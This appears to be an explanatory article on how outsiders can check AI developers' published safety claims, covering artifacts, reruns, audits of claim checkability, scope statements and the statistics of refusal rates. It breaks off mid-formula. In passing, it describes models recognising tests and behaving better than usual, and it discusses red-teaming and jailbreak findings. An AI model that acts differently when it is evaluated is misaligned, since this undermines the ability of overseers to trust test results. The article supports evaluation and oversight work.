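# How outsiders can check published AI safety and evaluation claims

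## What makes an AI safety claim checkable by outsiders

Companies that build large AI models usually release each one with a system card, a document that describes how the company tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. System cards and independent evaluators' reports contain safety claims, which are published claims that a system is safe enough, is adequately protected or falls below some danger threshold. These claims influence decisions about releasing, regulating and buying AI systems. A claim is checkable by outsiders if someone with no special arrangement with the company can test whether it is true.

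Outsiders can check an AI safety claim only if it is precise enough to be wrong and the developer provides fixed artifacts, a way to rerun the test, a route for submitting counterexamples, and an account of how the result might mislead. Suppose a developer states in a system card that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) use nearly this example in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a paper addressed to the machine-learning conference. They write that to evaluate the claim, a reader needs the set of requests, the procedure for judging the answers, the scoring rules and an identifier for the exact model version. Developers typically withhold the requests, omit the instructions given to the people who rated the answers, and give no reason for the threshold.

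If all five are in place and the stranger's own run also comes out at 94%, the stranger has confirmed the evidence the developer reported but has not shown that the model is safe. The test may have left out the most dangerous requests, or the remaining 6% may include the most harmful answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues make this distinction in the conference review they propose, which would certify the evidentiary status of a claim but not the safety of the model. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026), which sets out a format for publishing claims that others can contest, likewise acknowledges that public access to its own materials removes a barrier but not the limits of the method.

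### Who the outsider is

An outsider here is a reader with a public account and enough money to send a model thousands of requests, but not nearly enough to train one. This reader has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Privileged access covers anything the public lacks, including the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), internal logs, unreleased models and conversations with staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses different terms for different degrees of privileged access, with "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's internal states and "white-box" for a full one.

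Outsiders with only a public account can check some claims more easily than others. They can test a claimed refusal rate because it describes how the public product responds to harmful requests. A claim that a model lacks some dangerous skill is harder to test. *Expanding External Access* notes that filters around the product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that caps on the number of requests can stop a tester from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result. Reading the published documents closely does not make up for this limited access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

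### The five parts

A precise claim makes clear in advance what evidence would count against it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which evidence and arguments can bear, and says that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information. For example, "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests" is imprecise despite its number, because the figure depends on choices the sentence leaves open: whose list of harmful requests was used, in which languages, in one message or over a long conversation, and whether an answer that begins with a warning but then helps counts as a refusal. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the problem to three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match?

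Published safety claims vary considerably in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) and specifies that the test covered single responses, in English only. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that the model "responds more safely" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, but it gives no figure for the comparison and refers readers to the full system card. Even a figure may not help much if it is unclear what was measured. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an OpenAI system card in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted that three successive models scored 97.1%, 99.8% and 96.3% on one safety test, and objected that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring. Outsiders can't refute a claim of that kind with a bad result, because the developer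 can always reply that it meant something else.

An artifact is anything a claim depends on that its author can share, such as the model version, test questions, code, grading rules or logs. A fixed artifact has a permanent identifier, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file), so that outsiders can detect later changes. A model's identifier should refer to a snapshot, meaning one frozen version, because a company can replace the model behind a product name. Suppose that in November an outsider tests a claim published in September and gets a different score. If the artifacts weren't fixed, nobody can tell whether the September score was wrong or whether the model or the test has changed since.

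Tests and settings change. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic extended its single-turn tests to more policy areas and updated a small subset of the prompts. In its September 2026 account of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt (text the company places before the user's input) improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The same model can therefore have different refusal rates when tested with and without those instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may be accurate when reached but misleading within days or weeks.

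Besides the right files, an outsider who wants to rerun a test needs the harness, which is the software that feeds questions to the model, gives it tools and collects its answers, and the grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether each answer is a success or a failure. If the developer leaves these out, the rerun will usually fail, and the failure proves nothing because the outsider may have guessed the missing details wrongly. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites Raff's 2019 attempt to replicate results from 255 machine-learning papers. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them overall, but with 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who know their results hold may be readier to help, so the gap probably overstates the effect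 of that help. Still, anyone testing an AI company's claims from a public account should expect to be in the position Raff was in when authors did not reply, so the published materials need to include the information a helpful author would otherwise supply.

A claim's wording determines what counts as a counterexample, meaning a documented case that contradicts the claim as stated. A rerun that finds an 80% refusal rate contradicts a reported rate of 94%, but a single harmful request that the model answers does not, because the reported rate already allows for six in a hundred. Some reassuring claims are almost impossible to contradict. For example, Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards) for Claude Fable 5.1. This describes only the company's own search, so it would still be true, though no longer reassuring,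 if someone else found such a jailbreak the next day.

Someone who finds a counterexample needs a place to report it and some protection for having looked for it. Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers pay bounties for reports of safety flaws and share information about incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds legal safe harbors for good-faith research, and Vishwarupe and colleagues point to a proposal by Schaeffer and others for a "refutations and critiques" track at machine-learning conferences. Without such a route, the evidence tends to end up in a social-media thread, and the disputed claim stays in the system card uncorrected.

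Stated failure modes are the author's own list of ways the result could be wrong or fail to carry over to other settings. The 94% figure could mislead in several ways. The grader might mistake evasive help for a refusal. The test questions might have leaked into the model's training data (contamination). The testers might have tried less hard than a real attacker would to draw out the most the model can do (weak elicitation). Or the model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual (evaluation awareness). A reader who knows which of these the developer looked into, and which it did not, can tell what still needs checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained one such warning only after publication. The card came out on September 3, and the change log for September 9 records a new caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability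 across settings". Without that caution, readers of the first version could more easily have taken the results as a forecast for every use of the model.

### Re-analysis, reproduction and replication

Outsiders can recheck a result in three ways, which take quite different amounts of work. Re-analysis takes the least and means recomputing the published figure from the published data, without running the model again. If a developer released 1,000 graded answers, 940 of them marked as refusals, a reader might find that 40 of those "refusals" in fact supplied the information, which would lower the refusal rate from 94% to 90%. The reader could not tell from the file whether the answers came from the named model, or whether the model would give them again.

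In a reproduction, another team runs the same test with the original materials, while in a replication it tests the same claim with its own materials. These definitions follow the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, which used the two terms the other way round until 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the society swapped them, after discussions with a standards body, to match the rest of science. Computing papers from before the change may use the old definitions.

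Reproduction reveals unreported settings and unstable results, but it carries over any flaws in the original materials. Pineau and colleagues note that shared code may contain mistakes, which a second team will repeat by running it. Replication avoids this problem, but its results are harder to interpret because a different figure may only reflect different questions or chance. If a model's true refusal rate on some kind of request is 94%, as its developer claims, and an outsider writes 100 new requests of that kind, the number of refusals will fall between 89 and 98 about 97% of the time. A count of 91 is therefore no evidence against the claim, but a count of 80 is, provided that the new requests are of the kind the claim covers, which is usually the first point of dispute.

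The ACM gives papers badges that show how far such checking has gone. *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) sets the criteria and distinguishes between properties that the word "open" can cover. "Artifacts Available" means that the authors have placed materials in a public archive under a permanent identifier; a personal web page does not qualify. The materials don't have to be complete, and nobody has to have examined them. "Artifacts Evaluated" means that reviewers have examined the materials and found that they work, but the materials may never be made public. "Results Validated" means that someone other than the authors has obtained the main results, within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment. A paper can hold any one of these badges without the others. Vishwarupe and colleagues want similar labels for papers that make safety claims, including one for claims whose evidence only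 a confidential panel has seen.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science, and the philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory gains standing by surviving severe attempts to refute it. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) applies both ideas to safety claims, which he proposes treating as conjectures under test. In his view, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a benchmark score of 99.9%, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures. The same applies to the 6% of requests that a model with a 94% refusal rate did not refuse.

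Software engineers developed a related practice, the reproducible build, for security. Someone who downloads a program cannot easily tell whether it matches the published source code. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile that source and get a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the official one, which lets them detect a tampered copy. AI evaluations seldom allow such an exact comparison because most models generate text partly at random, so two properly conducted runs will differ slightly.

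In 2019, the NeurIPS conference began requiring every author to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Its items included a description of how the experiments were run, definitions of the reported statistics, and error bars. The conference also encouraged authors to release code, and 74.4% of accepted papers came with code in their final version, up from less than half the year before. The checklist had more mixed results. Authors vouched for their own answers, 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, and only 34% of reviewers found the answers useful in judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, wrote that they had no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of the work.

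*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* extended the demand for checkable claims from research papers to companies. It grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and began with the complaint that AI companies had adopted many ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked for claims precise enough to verify. They made ten recommendations for supporting such claims, including third-party audits, bounties, and public funding of computing power so that academics could test industry's claims. They conceded in a footnote that not every important claim can be verified, and that verification alone would not make AI development responsible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), also with Brundage as lead author, goes further. It argues that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems because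 many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, so auditors need secure access to them.

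## How many published safety claims outsiders can check

Only a few researchers have counted how many published claims about AI systems an outsider could test, and their counts are low. One audit of developers' documents found that readers could directly verify 21% of the claims. A larger audit rated 38% of all claims as well supported, but only 26% of safety claims. Neither audit gives a separate rate for safety claims in the system cards of the companies with the most capable models, so both are rough guides to how many of those claims outsiders can check.

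### Audits of individual claims

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether a reader could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on a six-field reproducibility rubric, and 13 (21%) passed. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test protocol, or readers could not access the context in which the developer ran the evaluation.

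Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. If the 61 claims were a random draw from a large pool, the true share in that pool could plausibly be between 13% and 33%. The real uncertainty is wider because claims from the same document tend to share faults. For example, a company that leaves out its grading rules for one test will often leave them out for the next. The 21% figure covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety. It also doesn't measure how many claims are true, since a claim can pass the rubric and then fail when someone runs the test.

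In *From Claims to Compliance*, another paper listed by ICML, Mahule studied a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a system does what its makers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards, short documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

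The overall figure is fairly precise, with an interval from 33.5% to 42.8%. The figure for safety claims is probably much less precise. Percentages of 26.3 and 28.1 could come from as few as 57 claims, in which case the plausible range for the well-supported share would be about 17% to 39%, which includes the overall average. The gap between safety and evaluation claims might also reflect the kind of document rather than the subject of the claim, if most of the evaluation claims came from HELM and most of the safety claims from model cards. HELM publishes its prompts and the models' answers, which few model cards do.

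The two audits also measured different things. A developer can support a claim with a detailed account of its own testing without giving readers a way to repeat the test. Such a claim might count as well supported in Mahule's audit but fail Chaudhury's rubric, so the 38% and the 21% could both be right even for the same documents.

### How often someone has checked

Even when outsiders can check a claim, they may not have done so. Navaie looked for outside checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on training models from human feedback, three on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety evaluation, two on the inner workings of models and one on robustness. A paper passed if it cited a replication by another team, an audit, red-teaming by outsiders or any other outside check of its main claim. None of the ten passed. With so few papers, the 95% confidence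 interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the result is compatible with as many as a quarter of alignment papers citing such a check.

Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. The pass rule can also miss replications, because authors can cite only the checks that exist when they finish writing, and other teams usually attempt a replication after publication. Searching later papers that cite the ten might find checks that the pilot missed.

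The pilot also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one met the standard for transparency. Most of these authors told readers that the result might not hold but didn't give them the materials to check it.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers, chosen by hand, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). A second coder scored three of them and agreed on 83% of the ratings. The average scores for independent verification were 0.75 for the four papers on human feedback, 1 for the paper on models' inner workings, 1 for the paper on robustness and 0 for the two on red-teaming and safety evaluation. The average across all eight is about 0.6, closer to "partial" than to "absent", which doesn't quite match Navaie's description of the scores as near zero in every group. The two papers with a zero, one of which is OpenAI's technical report on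 GPT-4, also scored zero for transparency and for maintaining their artifacts. Two papers are too few to prove much, but they resemble a company's system card more closely than the other six do.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other researchers have scored whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the Index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

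Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and corrections raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A reader who had only the companies' original documents would probably have found less than the final scores suggest.

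Only about a dozen of the 100 indicators concern what a checker needs, such as the code and prompts for a company's risk tests, a protocol for naming model versions, or a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. Many of the others cover things like water use, carbon emissions and the company's organisation chart. A developer could therefore get a high total without publishing any of its test prompts, and an average of 40 does not mean that outsiders can check 40% of safety claims.

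In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues counted an evaluation as externally reproducible only if the developer had released the code and prompts. They found that companies test their flagship models extensively but often publish too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the results. Overlap between training data and tests, known as contamination, can inflate scores, but none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much overlap there was for the tests it reported.

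Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, also gives an average score 17 points lower than in 2024. The published averages don't show how much of that decline comes from companies withholding more and how much from the new test. The team rewrote the test between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same, and the team deliberately made several of them stricter. It also scored a different set of companies, and only 30% of those it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some of the decline does come from companies withholding more. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

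The latest edition, from December 2025, covers the models that were each company's flagship in May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The scores do not cover the several generations of models, with new system cards, that both companies have released since.

### Are the most consequential claims the least checkable?

Vishwarupe and colleagues write that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure as the consequences of a claim grow. For safety claims about the most capable models, they find that disclosure instead shrinks as the consequences grow, which they call the "evidential inversion".

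They rank five kinds of claim and show that outsiders can check less as the consequences grow. Results on a standard image-recognition test have modest consequences, and authors usually release the code, the model and the test set. Capability benchmarks matter more, and developers often release the prompts. A safety score may influence a release decision, but developers give only a summary statistic. For a red-team finding that a model gives no significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, developers publish a written description but no protocol. The overall conclusion that a model poses little systemic risk may shape government policy, but readers can trace almost none of the method behind it.

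Their explanation is plausible, because the prompts and procedures that would let an outsider check a claim about weapons could also help someone build one. Developers therefore have a reason to withhold the materials behind their most important claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues give Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example, and they regard its disclosure as the most cooperative now available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. But key parts of the risk report remained redacted and the capability tests relied heavily on internal methods, so third parties could not reproduce the safety results.

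However, the ranking is their own judgement. They drew on the Transparency Index and on a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but did not have coders score a sample of claims. Some details are imprecise. Their example of a type of claim for which developers typically withhold the prompts is a refusal rate on HarmBench, whose harmful requests are public. They also cite the Index as evidence that companies have become less open about the methods behind their safety claims. They give the fall as nine points, but the Index reports about 17. They add that six developers scored zero on "model information", but that category covers matters such as a model's size and architecture, not how the developer tested its safety. The Index also had no clear standard for reproducible evaluations before 2025, so it cannot show a trend in them.

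A more basic difficulty is that the claims also change in kind as the ranking rises, from descriptive ones, such as a score on a named test, to normative ones, such as the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Rerunning a test isn't enough to confirm a normative conclusion, however much the developer publishes, because the conclusion also depends on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Part of the inversion would therefore remain even if developers released everything.

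The independent counts give the argument some support. In Mahule's count, safety claims were less well supported than the sample as a whole, and in Navaie's, the two safety-evaluation papers scored lowest on verification. In the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs average 78, while a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models prompt most of the concern about dangerous capabilities, averages 36. But IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open, so the reason for their higher scores may be their customers rather than the low stakes of their claims.

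There is also evidence that lower-stakes claims are harder to check than the ranking implies. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited published claims about models that engineers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. These claims are technical and have fairly modest consequences. Yet none of the 16 eligible sources had released the models' answers to individual test questions in a form that allowed a matched comparison, which a reader needs to reanalyze the results.

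According to these counts, outsiders cannot check most published claims about AI models, and safety claims may be somewhat harder to check than average. Nobody has yet shown that claims get steadily harder to check as their consequences rise, which is what Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude. Testing this would require applying one rubric to claims of differing importance from the same developers, and scoring descriptive and normative claims separately. The paper's proposal that researchers list each safety claim with the evidence for it does not depend on the result.

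### Would more disclosure lead to more checking?

Research on disclosure rules gives reasons to doubt that it would be enough for companies to publish more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data, and identifies three gaps between such rules and their aims.

The specification gap arises when a rule asks for information that cannot serve the rule's purpose. California, for instance, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data, partly to protect personal information, but people would need to query the dataset itself to learn whether it includes their data. The enforcement gap arises when nobody can make sure that a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues point out that someone who can only query a finished model cannot find out whether the people in its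 training data consented. The impact gap arises when accurate information changes neither what companies do nor what the public understands.

The Transparency Index gives a developer a point for disclosing which outside organisations evaluated its model before release. The developer can earn that point by naming the testers, but their names alone don't let anyone check what they found.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when buyers ask for disclosure directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors selling AI systems to public agencies to fill in a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions about how their product works and how they tested it. The researchers analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

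The agencies wanted to use the FactSheets to assess risks and decide what to buy, while vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. Vendors' answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that an agency would need. Vendors had reasons to be vague, including legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret their answers. The coalition did little to counter this. Its reviewers mainly checked FactSheets for completeness, not accuracy, and its public registry of FactSheets also serves as a searchable marketplace.

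The vendors in the interviews were mostly small firms, and none resembled the companies that publish claims about danger thresholds. But the incentives are similar, because a system card is also a company's public description of its own product. The study is good evidence that asking companies more questions and accepting answers in prose will not by itself produce claims that outsiders can test.

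The objection is weaker as an argument against releasing artifacts. An agency that has only a vendor's description of a test can only decide whether to believe it. If it also has the prompts, the grading rules and access to the same model version, it can run the test and check whether the description was accurate. Releasing these materials does not guarantee that anyone will do so.

Kuehnert and colleagues see some value in the FactSheets as a way to start a conversation in which an agency can ask follow-up questions and bring in outside evaluators. A city about to buy a product has the leverage to get answers, which a stranger with a public account usually lacks.

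## Stating a claim, its scope and its known failure modes

Outsiders need to know which result would contradict a claim before they can check it, even if the prompts and grading rules are public. Ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons that claims failed Chaudhury's audit, and it is often unclear which sentences are claims. For *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used software to extract 178 candidate statements from model documentation. Three of them then read every statement, settled disagreements by majority vote and kept 56 as safety claims. They had set the software to select broadly, so the other 122 statements don't show that the documentation was padded, but any outsider who reads a system card has to do the same sorting.

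The researchers also asked which claims an outsider could test by prompting. A claim qualifies if someone can write prompts whose visible responses give evidence about the behaviour it describes. A claim about a safety filter in isolation does not qualify, because a person with a public account sees only the whole product's responses.

### What would refute the claim

The easiest claim to establish is that a model can do something, because one repeatable demonstration is enough. A hundred failed attempts do not refute the claim, since the next prompt might work. For the same reason, no number of failed attempts can prove that no one can make the model do X, though a single counterexample refutes it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that if a model produces some harmful output only very rarely, a test will probably find nothing, just as it would if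 the model could never produce that output. Finding nothing therefore gives a reader almost no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

A single harmful answer would refute a claim that nobody can make the model misbehave, but it can support a claim about the rate of harmful answers. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts, and the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. We would expect about five harmful answers at 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. If the model gives exactly one, that result is about seven times as likely under the lower rate, by Kaur's formulas.

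Some claims compare one system with another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls these marginal claims and recommends them where nobody can quantify safety in absolute terms. Its example is a system "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" on relevant misuse tests. An outsider can refute this claim by running the same tests on both versions and finding that the new one does worse by more than chance would explain. The claim can be true even if both versions are unsafe. The paper recommends treating an absolute claim, such as that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents, as a placeholder for more specific claims, which an outsider would have to test instead.

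A claim that a model is below a danger threshold needs the most detail. The developer has to state the threshold and how hard the testers tried to push the model over it, since a weak attempt will find little in any model. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of drawing out harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if its risk is acceptable. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the two chances are 90% and 85%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. Readers therefore need to know how often the developer's attacks work on models with acceptable risk, as well as on dangerous ones.

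To estimate the first of those chances, testers need a positive control, a reference model they know has the dangerous capability. They run the same campaign against it and record how often they succeed. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate, and that without it nobody can judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides. Kaur concedes that the second chance is harder to estimate, because testers would have to know that a model was acceptable before measuring how often the campaign flagged it.

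How well a claim holds up when a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, for instance because it recognises the test, also depends on the form of the claim. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), if a model did something dangerous during a test, it remains true that the model can do it under those conditions, but a rate measured in the test becomes a weaker guide to the rate in use. A claim that a model falls below a threshold may be false in use even though its test result was below that threshold. Small changes in conditions can matter too. The paper cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

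### The claim inventory and the scope statement

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the NeurIPS conference require authors to list every safety claim in a claim inventory. For each claim, authors would state its scope, the artifacts a reader needs to evaluate it, how openly they will share those artifacts, and any uncertainty from restricted access, their testing method or later changes to the model.

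The paper includes a made-up inventory for a model called Frontier-7B. The inventory lists three items separately: a claim that the model stays below a threshold for help with weapons, a claim about refusal rates on public prompts, and an observation that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. The observation is labeled as context only. If all three had been in one paragraph, a reader might have taken the monitoring result as evidence for the threshold claim.

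The scope statement has four parts. The right-hand column below applies them to an invented version of the 94% claim.

| Part | What the authors state | Example for the 94% claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version they tested, such as a training checkpoint, a version with weakened refusals or the production configuration | The September snapshot in its production configuration, with the usual system prompt |
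| Environment | Whether they tested offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live system | Offline |
| Pipeline | Which elicitation, scoring, monitoring, post-processing and human review steps they included | Single English messages with no jailbreaks; output filter on; a model as grader |
| Uncertainty | What could separate the result from behaviour in use, including grader error and evaluation awareness | Sampling error of 2.3 points either way; grader error unknown; no check for evaluation awareness |

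If the statement is missing or vague, reviewers would ask for a revision and treat the claim as limited in scope. The Frontier-7B sample makes its scope clear in a few lines. It describes an offline test of a launch candidate, with refusals relaxed and all other safeguards switched off. The model was not set up as an agent that carries out tasks with tools, so readers can see that the result does not cover agents.

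The confidential reviewers in the sample also note that the grading model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of 200 prompts, and that the threshold calculation did not include this error. An error of that size could affect the result more than the random choice of test prompts. If a grader misjudged 8% of 400 answers, each time counting a harmful answer as a refusal, a reported refusal rate of 94% would really be 86%.

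One claim in the sample is that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The claim includes a 95% interval for the 23-point change, so a checklist that covered only whether an interval was given would miss the error. Someone still has to compare the claim's wording with its numbers.

### Which records can settle a claim

A scope statement tells outsiders what the developer tested, but they also need records that can show whether the claim is true. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give a criterion for this. Imagine two possible runs of a test, and suppose that the claim is true of one and false of the other. If both runs would leave the same record, nobody can use that record to decide the claim. Writing φ(τ) for the record left by a run τ, and c(τ) for whether the claim is true of that run, the record is sufficient only if, for every pair of possible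 runs,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests without help from an output filter, but keeps only the total, 376 refusals out of 400. A run with the filter on could have produced the same total, so outsiders can't verify the claim from the total alone. Recording the filter setting would remove that ambiguity. A digital signature on the total would not, because it shows only that nobody has altered the number.

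Zhu and Chang applied the criterion to 1,392 records of simulated sales between AI agents. They listed 12 claims that someone might want to check, such as how much profit the seller made and whether the two groups in a comparison differed only in the intended way. Reported outcomes, transcripts with outcomes, and ordinary signed receipts each settled none of the 12. The full ClaimReceipt record settled all 12, but Zhu and Chang had designed it around those claims. The more useful result is that even a complete transcript could be insufficient. It left out the buyers' private valuations, which are needed to recompute how much a buyer gained.

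A developer could also keep good records of its favourable runs and discard the rest. Zhu and Chang therefore check coverage separately, by comparing the records with a list of runs that the tester committed to in advance. In a second experiment, they listed 30 runs beforehand. When they withheld the final record of one run, their program returned "inconclusive" for coverage, even though the other 29 records were in order. The program cannot detect runs that a developer carried out but never listed.

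The evidence for the method comes from one hotel-booking simulation and essentially one family of models, and a single operator held all the cryptographic keys. When Zhu and Chang had a model predict the program's verdicts from the written specification, only 3 of 11 predictions were right. They treat this result as exploratory because they changed the procedure after a first attempt failed. The result still suggests that outsiders may not all read the specification the same way.

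### A 94% refusal rate on 400 prompts

Even with complete records, a rate from a sample of prompts is only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw. For a rate s on n independent prompts it is √(s(1 − s)/n). If a model refuses 376 of 400 harmful prompts, then

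standard error = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 91.7% to 96.3%.

Suppose an outsider draws 400 new prompts from the same pool and finds a refusal rate of 91%. This is below the developer's interval, but it does not refute the claim, because the outsider's figure has sampling error too. The standard error of the difference between two independent results is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 1.9 points. The three-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. If the outsider had found 90%, the gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, and the result would narrowly refute the claim. By this standard, about one in twenty outsiders would reject a correct claim by chance, so a narrow refutation is a good reason to run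 a larger test.

The wording of a claim can change whether an outsider's result counts against it. The calculation above assumes that the developer offers 94% as an estimate from its own 400 prompts. If the developer instead states that the true rate is at least 94%, only the outsider's figure has sampling error, and a result of 91% counts against the claim. A model with a true refusal rate of 94% would refuse 364 (91%) or fewer of 400 such requests only about one time in a hundred.

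Small differences require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 94% to 91%, the developer and the outsider would each need about 1,200 prompts. Differences between low failure rates are even harder to detect. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another does so half as often, Kaur calculates that showing this difference takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The largest of the eight test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts.

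An outsider who reuses the developer's prompts needs a different calculation, a paired test, which compares the two results for each prompt. Both runs contain the same easy and difficult prompts, so much of the random variation from choosing prompts cancels out. Suppose the developer's run had 376 refusals and the rerun has 364. If 16 prompts switched from refusal to a harmful answer and 4 switched the other way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if switches in both directions were equally likely. If 36 switched one way and 24 the other, the figure would be about 15%. The totals are the same in both cases, so the outsider needs the developer's result for every prompt. A clear difference on the same prompts also suggests that the model, the settings or the grader changed.

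All these formulas assume the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a first approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates with ten versions each, and ρ was 0.1, they would count as about 210 independent prompts. The interval would widen to 90.8%–97.2%.

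Many evaluators skip this correction. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The corrections are not difficult, and *evalci* (2026), a standalone software library for comparing evaluation results, implements them using methods that are decades old.

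The developer also has to say what it counted. Kaur gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported four harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but counted prompts instead of responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user would experience.

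### When a test finds no failures

The standard-error formula breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives an error of zero. We can still work out how high the true failure rate might be. If that rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

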